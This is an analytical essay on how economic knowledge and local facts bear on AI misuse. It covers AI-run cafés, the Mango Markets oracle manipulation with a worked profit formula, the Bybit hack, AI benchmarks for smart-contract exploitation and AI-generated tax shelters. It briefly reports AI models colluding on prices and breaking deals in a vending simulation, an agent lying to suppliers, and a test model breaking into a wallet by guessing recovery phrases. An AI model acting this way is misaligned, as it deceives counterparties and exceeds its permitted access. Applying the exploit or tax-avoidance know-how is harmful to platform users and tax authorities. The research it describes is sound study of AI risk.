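In Stockholm, Andon Labs opened a café run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. The agent unintentionally repeated part of de Soto's experiment. It arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Its application for the seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison (2026), who quotes Andon Labs' account, reports that the police sent the application back for revision. The agent eventually got the permit.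 An applicant with very little local knowledge can learn the rest from an office that explains what is wrong with a form and accepts a corrected one. Willison objects that this wastes the time of officials who never agreed to take part.

The same agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff explained the problem, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The egg order shows a missing local fact, but the tomatoes look more like poor judgement, since recognising that mistake requires no knowledge of the café. The café earned 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By the time of UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*, sales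 had passed $5,700, but the agent had spent much of its starting budget of over $21,000, largely on setting up.

Neither shop is a good guide to the limits of AI at the end of 2026. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the strongest current models, and even a skilled human might lose money on a new gift shop in its first five months.

Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, and that the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. In a competitive version from August 2026, three models ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending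 Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

Introductory economics courses cover price-fixing and cheating on price-fixing agreements. The only specific facts the models needed were their rivals' email addresses and prices. The simulation provides such facts as text, so a high score mainly reflects judgement. It is little evidence that a model would notice that a café has no stove.

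Some profitable moves do not require true particulars. Daily Sabah reports that in an earlier vending simulation, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal. In bargaining theory, a rival offer strengthens a buyer's position, and a supplier who can't check the offer may give way to an invented one. Such a bluff only has to be believed, whereas Claudius lost by inventing an account because a payment has to reach a real one.

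### Whether training text already holds the skill

Much of the knowledge Polanyi called tacit may be less hidden than he thought. Shopkeepers write manuals, their customers complain on forums, and court files describe in detail how deals went wrong. A model trained on enough of this material may have learned skills that none of the writers could have stated as rules.

Polanyi's argument concerns what people can report about their own skills. It does not rule out learning a skill by studying thousands of performances, because that does not depend on such reports. Engineers have built robots that balance on bicycles without needing cyclists to explain how they do it.

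Nobody trained the models in Project Vend specifically as shopkeepers, yet in the second phase better instructions corrected several of their bad habits. An instruction to check the cost first helps only someone who already knows how to check it and what to do with the answer, so the models probably had much of the skill already. This evidence is limited, because newer models were introduced during the same phase and may explain some of the improvement.

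The objection is much weaker for local knowledge. No manual records that one café in Stockholm lacks a stove, because the people who work there can see it and have no reason to write it down. People also avoid recording what could get them into trouble, such as the bribes an official expects. Even when local facts are recorded, they go out of date. A model can learn from accounts of de Soto's experiment that officials in Lima asked for ten bribes in the 1980s. This is a good reason to expect delays and demands in similar offices, but an applicant would still have to find out what the clerk at a particular window wants today. For later readers, the operational facts from Lima have become something closer to general theory.

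Filtering out economics textbooks would therefore leave much of a model's commercial skill in place. Local facts are often missing from the training data, and an agent learns them on the job. Luna has security cameras, an email account and a phone line, and Mona learned about the stove from the baristas.

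## Two cryptocurrency thefts: Mango Markets and Bybit

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts instead of firms. Their code, the assets they hold and all their past transactions are usually public. In 2022, a trader emptied one such service, Mango Markets, using market theory and information that anyone could read. In 2025, hackers took about 13 times as much from Bybit, a conventional cryptocurrency exchange, but they needed facts that only a few people knew.

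### How a DeFi lending market values collateral

A DeFi lending market takes deposits from some users and lends them to others. Borrowers are often anonymous, so lenders can't check their income or sue them, and must rely on collateral instead. A borrower deposits assets and can then withdraw other assets worth up to a set share of the deposit's value.

The contract needs a price to work out that value, but a smart contract cannot directly read data from outside its own blockchain. It gets the price from an oracle, a program that brings outside data onto the blockchain. The oracle typically reports the asset's most recent trading prices on a few exchanges.

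This works well for bitcoin, because so many people trade it that pushing its price up tenfold would cost an enormous amount. But when few people trade a token, only a handful of sellers may have offers open at any moment, and a modest purchase uses them up. The price of the last trade then sets the value of every token used as collateral, although nobody could sell many of them at that price.

Suppose a trader holds 100 million tokens priced at 10 cents each, and a lending market lends half the value of collateral. The holding is worth $10 million, so the trader can borrow $5 million. Suppose also that sellers on the exchanges offer 100,000 tokens at each one-cent step from 11 cents to $1. Buying all 9 million tokens costs about $5 million and raises the price to $1. The original holding now counts as $100 million of collateral, so the trader can borrow $50 million. If the trader never repays,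 the profit is $35 million, which is the $50 million loan minus the $10 million holding and the $5 million spent on raising the price.

In a market ten times as deep, the same price rise would cost $50 million, and the trader would lose money even after reselling all the purchased tokens at the old price. The profit also depends on how much is available to borrow. If other users have deposited only $20 million, the profit falls to $5 million.

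In general, the profit is min(λNp₁, L) − Np₀ − C, where N is the number of tokens, p₀ and p₁ are the token's prices before and after the price is moved, λ is the lending ratio, L is the money available to borrow, and C is the cost of moving the price. If C is small enough, a trader in a thin market can make the quoted price wrong instead of having to find an asset that is already misquoted, as a borrower with overvalued shares must.

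### What happened at Mango Markets

Mango Markets opened in early 2021 on the Solana blockchain. Its oracle averaged prices from three exchanges, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), which the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, filed in its civil case against the trader, Avraham Eisenberg. He used MNGO, a token that Mango issued and that let holders vote on how to run the platform.

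Eisenberg began with swaps on MNGO, contracts whose value follows the token's price without anyone having to own the token. Buying 400 million tokens instead would have equalled more than four months of trading on one of the three exchanges, where about 3 million changed hands on a normal day. He opened two anonymous accounts on Mango and put $5 million into each. One account bet that MNGO would rise, on over 400 million swaps worth about $19 million, and the other took the opposite side.

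On 11 October 2022 he bought MNGO on all three exchanges within half an hour. On one exchange he bought just over a million tokens, about eight hours' usual trading volume there, for a little over $75,000, and the price rose from 4 cents to 45. He paid only about 7.5 cents a token on average because he bought most of them before the price had risen far. The price reached 13 cents on another exchange and 91 cents on the third. Mango's price for the swaps rose from 4 cents to 54.

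The winning account now showed a position worth over $200 million. The losing account owed that gain and had only $5 million to pay it, but Mango counted the gain as collateral anyway. Eisenberg used it to withdraw $114 million in bitcoin, ether and other assets, which was everything the platform had available to lend. When he stopped buying, MNGO fell to about 2 cents, half its original price. At that price the winning account had lost at least $8 million on its swaps, more than its deposit, so nothing of value secured the loan. Kristin Johnson, a commissioner at the regulator, said the scheme had essentially bankrupted the platform (Johnson (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Action Against Market Manipulation*).

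Eisenberg then bargained over the money. Mango's published scheme for rewarding people who reported flaws paid 10 per cent of the amount at risk, up to $1 million, and excluded anyone who had already exploited the flaw. Eisenberg first offered to return about $51 million. The token holders then voted for a deal in which he returned about $67 million, kept $47 million as a reward, which was 47 times the published maximum, and faced no criminal complaint from Mango. The rules had little influence on the settlement because he had the money and Mango's users wanted it back. The deal did not bind the authorities, who arrested him within three months.

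### What the trader had to know

DeFi traders already knew the idea behind the plan. Six days before the trades, according to chat messages that the CFTC quotes from a journalist, Eisenberg mentioned a platform that might lead to a nine-figure payday. Another member of the chat immediately asked whether he meant the usual trick of manipulating an oracle, and he replied, "Sorta."

Other traders knew the trick, but platforms where it would work were scarce. Eisenberg reportedly told the journalist afterwards that he had been exploring several lending platforms that accepted small tokens. He knew from theory to look for a token with little trading, a price feed from a few exchanges, and a large sum available to borrow. He could find all three in public information and work out the size of the possible loan with arithmetic.

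The one fact Eisenberg lacked was how many owners of MNGO would start selling once the price rose. In the chat, he said it was "a bit unknown about how much hidden liquidity steps in". This makes C uncertain in the formula above. He could not have found the answer in theory or public records, because some of those owners had probably not decided. A similar gap in their knowledge ruined Long-Term Capital Management's partners, but Eisenberg could risk guessing because his losses were limited to the $5 million in the losing account of the matched bet, plus whatever he lost on the tokens he bought.

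The plan also needed a $10 million deposit. Few people who understood the trick had that much, so knowledge alone doesn't explain why one trader carried it out and others did not. He also hid his identity, using false identification at one exchange and software that made him appear to be in Poland at another. But he needed no password or inside contact at Mango, which let anyone trade without giving a name.

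It is hard to say whether he could have managed without the theory. Someone who didn't know it could have followed a complete recipe, but the recipe would have had to name the platform and the token, and it would have stopped working when Mango changed its settings. Without a recipe, someone who didn't understand collateral would have had no reason to be interested in a small token with few buyers.

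### Whether it was a crime

Four days after the trades, Eisenberg wrote publicly that his team had made "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed", and that the developers had not fully anticipated the consequences of their settings. Three US authorities disagreed. Besides the criminal charges and the derivatives regulator's case, the SEC's *Avraham Eisenberg* (2023) announced a civil case that treated MNGO as a security, subject to the rules for shares.

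In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that this left the Justice Department to decide whether to retry Eisenberg on those charges. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had told Mango anything false.

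The acquittal depended on how few rules Mango had published. It had no terms of service. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's finding that the platform offered "just the word 'borrow'", and that the button could equally have said "access collateral". No evidence at trial showed that a user who pressed it had promised to repay. The government argued that pressing it implied the collateral was valuable. The judge answered that the platform had measured the value itself, so Eisenberg had not misstated it.

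Prosecutors appealed, and in December 2025 they argued that the word "borrow" implies repayment. They also pointed to the instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. In their view the smart contract was ordinary software, like the programs banks use to approve loans, and people could pause or change it, as they did after the trades. This seems a strong reply to the idea that nobody can defraud a machine. If a bank's loan program accepted a forged payslip, most people would say the bank had been deceived. But Eisenberg's defence depends on the difference between that case and his, since he forged nothing on Mango and had actually paid the prices in question.

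He made those purchases on other exchanges, where Mango's code did not apply. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the alleged manipulation on those exchanges by its effect on the wider market. A trader who argues that a platform's code allowed a trade is therefore defending only part of the plan.

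Eisenberg's acquittal still stood in November 2026, when another judge reached a similar result. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno had made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting a design flaw in software used on the Ethereum blockchain, at the expense of automated trading programs. A jury failed to agree on a verdict in 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them because prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation, according to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026). She compared the case with Eisenberg's and described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Her ruling covered only the crimes charged. She did not say that the brothers had behaved well or had broken no other law.

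Eisenberg received a separate four-year prison sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him over Mango.

The dispute matters for limits on AI systems because a developer might hope to leave a system's economic knowledge in place and have it refuse illegal plans. The system would have had to decide whether this plan was illegal, and a jury and a judge reached opposite conclusions on that question.

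### Bybit

Bybit is a company-run exchange that holds its customers' assets for them. On or about 21 February 2025, hackers stole virtual assets worth about $1.5 billion from it. Days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers whose activity the bureau calls TraderTraitor. The bureau had tracked them since 2022 for attacks on blockchain companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* identifies them as a unit of North Korea's main foreign intelligence service.

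Bybit said a hacker had gained control of one of its wallets for ether, Ethereum's currency, and moved the contents to an unidentified address, the South China Morning Post reported. Several employees had to approve each transfer from this wallet with their own secret keys. Investigators concluded that the hackers had first compromised the computer of a developer at the firm that supplied the wallet software. From there they planted malicious code that changed what Bybit's employees saw when they reviewed a transfer. The employees believed they were signing a routine transfer and, according to the Wilson Center, realized something was wrong only after the money was gone.

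The hackers needed to know which supplier Bybit used, whose computer gave access to the software, and what the employees expected to see when they signed. They needed hardly any economics. An outsider could read the wallet's balance on the public blockchain and might have identified the wallet software the same way. But textbooks and public records would not have given the hackers access to the developer's computer. They had to break into it, and once inside they could learn more.

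The secret keys, each in effect a very long random number, were the best-protected facts in the procedure. The hackers never needed to learn them, because the people who held the keys used them on the hackers' behalf. An arbitrary fact can therefore stay secret and still fail to protect the money. But the hackers needed other operational facts to get around the keys, and they had no general theory that could have replaced those facts.

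The theft also weakens Luuk's point about institutions that require several people to approve a transfer. Bybit required several approvers, but they all relied on the same software to see what they were approving, so the attackers deceived all of them with one piece of malicious code. The separate approval channel that Luuk also mentions might well have stopped the transfer, provided the channel did not depend on the same supplier.

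After the theft, the FBI used operational facts against the thieves by publishing about fifty addresses that held or had held the stolen assets and asking exchanges and other firms to block transactions connected with them. By then the hackers had converted some of the assets into bitcoin and other currencies and spread them over thousands of addresses. A list like this goes out of date quickly because each address is useful only until the thieves move the money.

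### Comparing the two

| | Mango Markets | Bybit |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Collateral, thin markets and the option to default | Computer intrusion and deception, with very little economics |
| Published rules | How the platform priced collateral and limited loans | How the wallet software handled approvals |
| Facts anyone could look up | The token's trading volume and the money available to borrow | The balance of the wallet |
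| Facts nobody could look up | How many owners would sell as the price rose | How to reach the developer's computer, and what the signers expected to see |
| Other requirements | At least $10 million and some false identification | Skilled hackers and access to a supplier |

A system with no economic knowledge would have struggled to think of the Mango plan, but the Bybit hackers needed to know little about economics beyond the fact that the wallet held a great deal of money. Withholding operational details would have hindered the Bybit hackers more, because they could not have taken the money without reaching the developer's computer. It would have done little to prevent the Mango theft, because the exchanges published their prices and the blockchain made the platform's assets public. Mango could have protected itself without withholding any information, by lending less against thinly traded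 tokens.

Eisenberg's plan was also easier to repeat than the Bybit theft. It would have worked on any platform with similar settings, and he had examined several. Public code is therefore an obvious place to test AI agents, and researchers have since done so. The facts about Bybit's signing routine were useless against an exchange with a different routine, and they became mostly useless at Bybit as soon as the staff noticed the theft.

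Two cases can't establish how cryptocurrency losses as a whole divide between design flaws and compromised people or keys, but they suggest that the answer depends on whether one counts incidents or value. The Bybit theft was worth about 13 times the Mango loss, so it would equal the combined value of about 13 design-flaw losses of Mango's size. A tally by value can therefore make private operational facts look like the main danger even in a year when most thefts didn't require any.

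The categories are also less clear than they sound. The hackers who stole from Bybit used malicious code to deceive the people who held the keys, and they planted it by compromising a third party's computer. Mango's code worked as its developers had written it, and the flaw was the economic assumption that a token's last price was a fair measure of what it would sell for. Counting both thefts under "code" would hide the difference in what the attackers had to know.

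## AI agents tested on smart contracts with public code

Avraham Eisenberg examined several lending platforms before choosing Mango Markets. An AI agent can search much faster, because it can read a contract's code, look up what the contract holds and rehearse an attack on a private copy of the blockchain. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a set of test problems that measures how much money AI agents could steal this way. It was a joint project of Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI researchers.

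### How SCONE-bench works

The test problems are 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two similar blockchains. For each one, the researchers copied the blockchain at a chosen moment, so the agent could trade on the copy without touching real money. The agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a script that profited from it. The researchers converted the agent's gains into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack.

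The agent received the contract's source code, its token balances, the current values of its variables and details of the exchanges where its tokens traded. It also had software for testing transactions and finding the best way to swap tokens. It started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, which in ether would be worth billions of dollars. This balance is less unrealistic than it sounds, because real attackers can often take out a flash loan, a large loan repaid within the same transaction.

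The researchers left out attacks that relied on deceiving people or stealing private keys, such as the Bybit theft, because these were beyond the agents' abilities. Some wallets are easier to get into, however. Schenck (2026) reports in *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* that an OpenAI test model that needed funds for a task got into a wallet by trying common recovery phrases, the lists of words that restore access.

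Each agent therefore received the published rules, as code, and most of the operational facts. It had to supply the general skills of reading an unfamiliar program, finding a flaw and exploiting it for profit.

### Results on past attacks

Ten models, with eight attempts at each contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Many of these attacks were already public when the models were trained, so a model might have remembered a published attack instead of working it out.

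To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, or 56 per cent, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, the best agents had exploited 2 per cent, for about $5,000.

Two of the 19 flaws accounted for 92 per cent of the money, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each.

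### What a search costs

The researchers already knew that every contract in the benchmark had a flaw, so these results don't show whether searching for flaws is profitable. To find out, they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. Both agents found two new flaws, with a total value of $3,694. In one contract, a function for estimating rewards mistakenly changed the contract's records. The other contract failed to check who was entitled to withdraw certain fees.

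Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. It found two flaws, at a cost of $1,738 per flaw. Average revenue was $1,847 per exploit, so the profit was $109 per exploit and $218 for the whole search. At that cost and revenue, an agent breaks even if it finds one flaw per 1,514 contracts (1,847 ÷ 1.22). GPT-5 found about one per 1,425. The costs include only model usage fees, not the researchers' time.

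Almost all the money went to running the agent on contracts that yielded nothing. Someone who already knew which two contracts were flawed could have run the agent on those alone for about $2.44, so this operational fact would have saved nearly the entire cost of the search.

Public balances saved even more money. The researchers started with 23,500 contracts that met their other conditions and kept only those whose tokens had at least $1,000 available to trade against on exchanges. Without that filter, the search would have cost about $28,700 at the same price per contract. Nearly all of the extra $25,000 would probably have been wasted, because so little money could be taken from the added contracts. If the balances had been secret, the search would have made a large loss with the same model.

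The flaw in the reward function was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it in October 2025, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available.

Other people also found both flaws. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the funds at risk from the reward flaw, an anonymous hacker recovered them and returned them to their owners. An attacker took about $1,000 through the fee flaw four days after the agent had found it. An agent's expected revenue is lower than the value of the flaws it finds because someone else may take the money first.

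However, Xiao and colleagues estimated that, with the same budget, an attacker could get 3.4 times as many successful exploits as six months earlier. If the cost of the whole search fell by that factor, profit per exploit would rise from $109 to about $1,340, even if the agent stole no more. But the 3.4 figure is based on successful attempts, and most of the cost of a search comes from unsuccessful ones.

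### Newer models and other benchmarks

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported a rerun with 12 exploits from after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general release, succeeded on all 12 and took about $35 million. That was $15 million more than the next best model tested. Only one other model, Claude Opus 4.7, exploited Truebit, a platform that lost about $26 million in the real attack (*At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform*, The Record, 2026). If Mythos Preview took a similar amount from Truebit, that one contract accounted for about three-quarters of its total.

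Cheng and colleagues calculate that the revenue of Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before. This trend is hard to interpret because total revenue jumps whenever a model first exploits a contract that holds a lot of money, even if its skill has improved only slightly. The number of successful exploits is a better guide to skill, but it can't show further progress once a model succeeds on 12 out of 12. Later models are probably at least as good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as a modest improvement on cybersecurity benchmarks, and notes that some people rate GPT-5.5 as equal to Mythos Preview on a range of them.

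*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger academic benchmark built from the same public collection of attacks as SCONE-bench. It covers 541 incidents and tests exploitation on 200 of them. The agent starts out knowing which function is flawed and what type of flaw it has, but must look up the code and balances with the tools provided. Its score on each contract is its profit as a share of the real attacker's, capped at 100 per cent.

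| Model | Average score | Total simulated profit | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $45.5 million | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | $35.0 million | $0.70 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same, but GPT-5.5 took more than twice as much money. GLM-5.1 scored far lower than GPT-5.4 and still took more. Some models must have succeeded on richer contracts. Across all incidents in the collection, real attackers made a median of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million, so a few contracts can easily decide the ranking by money taken.

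### Skill and money

Within each benchmark, every model received the same facts about a contract, so the differences in scores came mostly from general skill. Xiao and colleagues attribute the progress during 2025 to better tool use, better error recovery and the ability to carry out longer tasks, none of which is knowledge of economics.

The types of flaw suggest that economics was often unnecessary. In Huang and colleagues' collection, 23 per cent of incidents involved manipulating a price, as at Mango Markets, and 32 per cent involved faulty accounting in the contract itself. Most of the others were programming mistakes, such as letting anyone use a function meant for the owner. An agent that had never learned how thin markets behave could presumably find many of these mistakes. It would still have to know that stolen tokens are worth little until they are sold, but this is basic economics,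 and in SCONE-bench the agent had a program to find the best route for selling.

Xiao and colleagues argue that how much an agent can steal depends mainly on how much the contract holds. This is partly obvious, since an attacker cannot take more than the contract's balance. But in 48 contracts that attackers exploited in 2025, they also found practically no correlation between the size of the loss and the complexity of the code. The contracts that hold the most money are therefore not reliably the hardest to break, and an attacker with modest skill can profit by looking up balances first.

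An agent's skill also affects how much it takes. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same vulnerability. GPT-5 drained a single pool of money, while Opus 4.5 looked for every pool that traded the vulnerable token. Nobody had told either model to do this. Opus 4.5 took the extra $2.4 million by using a general idea, that a flaw in one place probably exists in others, to find more operational facts.

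### When agents have to collect the facts

Agents did much worse in a test that gave them less help. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used 22 attacks that took place after every tested model was released. Agents had six hours for each, but they had to look up the state of the blockchain, obtain the tokens they needed and carry out a profitable attack without hints. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 incidents that the researchers could grade. None of the agents' 110 attempts to exploit a flaw made a profit.

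Most agents spent their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan. They often didn't know enough about the other contracts the target depended on. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others couldn't put the necessary steps in order.

Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models that failed on all 22. In SCONE-bench, the older Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of 20 contracts that attackers hit after its training data ended. Part of the gap may come from harder incidents or from the eight attempts SCONE-bench allowed, but SCONE-bench also supplied balances, exchange details and plenty of capital. Opus 4.6 also did much better in CyberChainBench, scoring 37.4 per cent, when it was told where the flaw was. Peng and colleagues also cite EVMBench, an earlier benchmark from OpenAI and two partners, in which hints from people raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2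 to 95.7 per cent.

All the facts the agents lacked were public, but working out which ones to fetch takes general skill. A person who supplies the right specific facts can therefore make up for some of the skill an agent lacks, at least with the models of early 2026. Mythos Preview's perfect score came from an updated SCONE-bench, so it is unclear how well the model would do if it had to find everything itself.

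Models may also learn specific facts about attacks from their training data without anyone intending it. When Huang and colleagues asked agents to find flaws without hints, Opus 4.7 scored 36.3 per cent on incidents from before its training data ended and 20.9 per cent on later ones. Its score for exploiting flaws fell much less, from 44.9 to 38.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models had read accounts of the older attacks, which helped them recognise the flaws, but that they still had to write the exploits themselves.

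### Banks and other private systems

A smart contract is an unusually convenient target because its code and balance are public and no employee has to approve a payment. The owner can withhold the source code, but Yang, Qin and colleagues point out in *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) that most blockchains cannot hide the binary code, the version that machines run. About a fifth of the incidents in CyberChainBench involved contracts whose source code was withheld.

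Xiao and colleagues argue that their results partly apply to other software, because the skills that agents use on smart contracts, such as long chains of reasoning and repeated testing, work on any program. They expect attackers to start with open-source code and move on to proprietary software as agents get better at reverse engineering, or working out how a program operates from its compiled form.

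Good evidence supports the claim about open-source code. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 41 old flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control over the program in 21 cases, and no other model did so with the same tools. But the researchers gave each model a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, so this test, like SCONE-bench, provides little evidence of how an agent would perform without the code.

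Reverse engineering also requires a copy of the program. Customers have a copy of their bank's phone app, but the software that approves transfers runs on the bank's own computers, and an outsider would have to break in to read it. An agent can fail a hundred times on a private copy of a smart contract, but an outsider has no exact copy of the bank to practice on, and a hundred failed transfers at the real bank would probably attract attention. Hidden balances protect a bank less, because everyone knows that banks have money.

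Recent attacks in India suggest that these obstacles delay attackers more than they stop them. In November 2026, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that had led to unauthorized payments at banks and financial firms. The attackers changed business records or approval relationships, then let the legitimate payment process send the money, according to *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026). *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (IANS, 2026) reports that the attacks had also spread to companies that support government payments.

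Like the Bybit hackers, these attackers needed private operational facts, such as which records controlled a payment and whose approval counted. CERT-In has not disclosed how much they took or exactly how much of the work AI did. It reported that in one campaign, AI agents cut the time between breaking in and achieving the attackers' goal from days to a few hours. A bank that relies on outsiders not knowing its procedures therefore has much less time to notice an intruder learning them.

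## Tax strategies written by language models

Anyone can read tax law, like the code of a smart contract, and search for a profitable combination of rules. A smart contract pays out at once, but a tax authority can examine a tax saving years later and ask a court to cancel it. Researchers have tested whether language models can find such combinations, and court cases show what happened to people who used similar ones.

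### How a tax strategy is built

Many strategies create a loss that exists mainly for tax purposes. The size of a loss depends on the asset's "basis", which is roughly what the owner paid for it. An owner who sells an asset with a basis of $100 for $20 has a loss of $80, which they can subtract from other taxable gains. A foreigner who owes no US tax has no use for such a loss, but an American with large gains might pay for it.

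For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) built the Shelter Check dataset from 36 known US tax strategies and split each into the same parts. The first strategy moves a loss from a foreigner to an American.

| Part | In the first strategy |
|---|---|
| Authorities | The text of the relevant law, including section 1015(b) of the tax code |
| Background facts | A foreign person owns an asset with a basis of $100 and a value of $20 |
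| Goals | An American taxpayer gets an $80 loss, and the foreigner keeps property rights worth $20 |
| Steps | Five, starting with the foreigner giving the asset to a trust; in the fourth, the American gains the sole power to claim the contents of a subtrust |
| Analysis | A numbered legal argument, starting with the point that the trust takes over the $100 basis |

The legal authorities are published rules, while a real client's background facts would be operational facts. The general theory is that a loss is worth most to whoever pays the most tax. The economist Joseph Stiglitz listed three kinds of tax avoidance: shifting income to someone who pays less tax, shifting it to a lower rate, and postponing the tax. Of the 36 strategies, 15 fit his list. The other 21 depend on the wording of the law, so they probably require close reading more than economics.

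### What the IRS leaves out

Most of the strategies come from the public list of abusive transactions kept by the IRS, the US tax authority. According to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, the public sources never give enough detail to carry out a scheme, because the IRS does not want to show unscrupulous taxpayers how to do it.

The IRS has to publish some details of a listed tax scheme so that taxpayers and advisers can recognise and report it. Its *Common Trust Fund Straddle Tax Shelter* (2003) gives the order of the trades, each investor's percentage share and the accounting rule that makes the scheme work. It omits the terms of the trades, the wording of the trust documents and the names of any banks or investors who took part.

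Experts needed at least nine hours to turn each public description into a working strategy and check it, or at least 324 hours for all 36. Many US tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, so reconstructing one scheme might cost about $9,000. That is a serious expense for a research project but a trivial one for someone hoping to save millions in tax. Experts can therefore work out most of the missing legal details, and leaving them out delays people who can afford a good lawyer but doesn't stop them.

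Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 strategies to IRS researchers but published only five, partly so that nobody could use the full set to help taxpayers avoid tax.

### How the models scored

In the first test, each model had to fill in a missing step of a strategy, given the legal authorities, background facts, goals and all the other steps. At best, models gave an answer equivalent to the original for slightly over half of 144 missing steps. Public descriptions of the strategies were almost certainly in the training data, so the researchers concluded from these results that the models had memorized little, perhaps because the descriptions were so vague.

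In a harder test, models received only the legal authorities, background facts and goals, and had to write the whole strategy. A tax expert gave full marks to any strategy that worked under the supplied law and was commercially realistic, even if it differed from the original. OpenAI's o1-preview earned full marks for 11 of 36 strategies, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 7.

The prompts gave the models a lot of help. US tax law runs to hundreds of thousands of pages, and the researchers had narrowed the legal authorities to the passages that each known strategy used. Someone starting without a known strategy would have to find those passages first. The prompts also included a taxpayer whose circumstances fitted the strategy.

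A person using a model this way needs to know which of its strategies work. To test whether models could tell, the researchers made each strategy certain to fail by replacing one step. They then asked the models whether it was "viable", meaning its legal basis was reasonable enough to potentially avoid penalties.

| Model | Original strategies judged viable | Broken strategies judged viable |
|---|---|---|
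| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (no step-by-step reasoning) | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

The three reasoning models did better when asked whether the broken strategies were "correct", and accepted none. But the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until the models rejected every broken strategy, because the models kept inventing facts that would let a strategy succeed.

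If o3 screened o1-preview's 36 strategies and made errors at the rates in the table, it would accept about 11 working strategies and 8 of the 25 others. Around two in five of the accepted strategies would therefore need more work or fail altogether. When o3 actually graded a sample of the strategies written by models, its marks had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with the expert's.

These scores are out of date. The strategies came from models released in 2024, and the graders date from 2024 and 2025. Current models are almost certainly better at both writing and grading tax strategies.

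### An apparently new strategy

One of o1-preview's 11 successes seems to be new. The researchers searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources for it and found nothing. It could have come from a private tax plan in the training data, but they consider this unlikely because advisers guard such plans closely.

The strategy combines a common trust fund, which is a pool of money that a bank invests for several trusts, with a straddle, which is a pair of opposite bets. When the market moves, one half of the straddle gains what the other half loses. The fund passes its gains and losses to its members according to their shares in each accounting period.

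For example, suppose a taxpayer owns 80 per cent ($16 million) of a $20 million fund, and the straddle has produced a $10 million loss on one side and a $10 million gain on the other.

1. The fund closes the losing half, and $8 million of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
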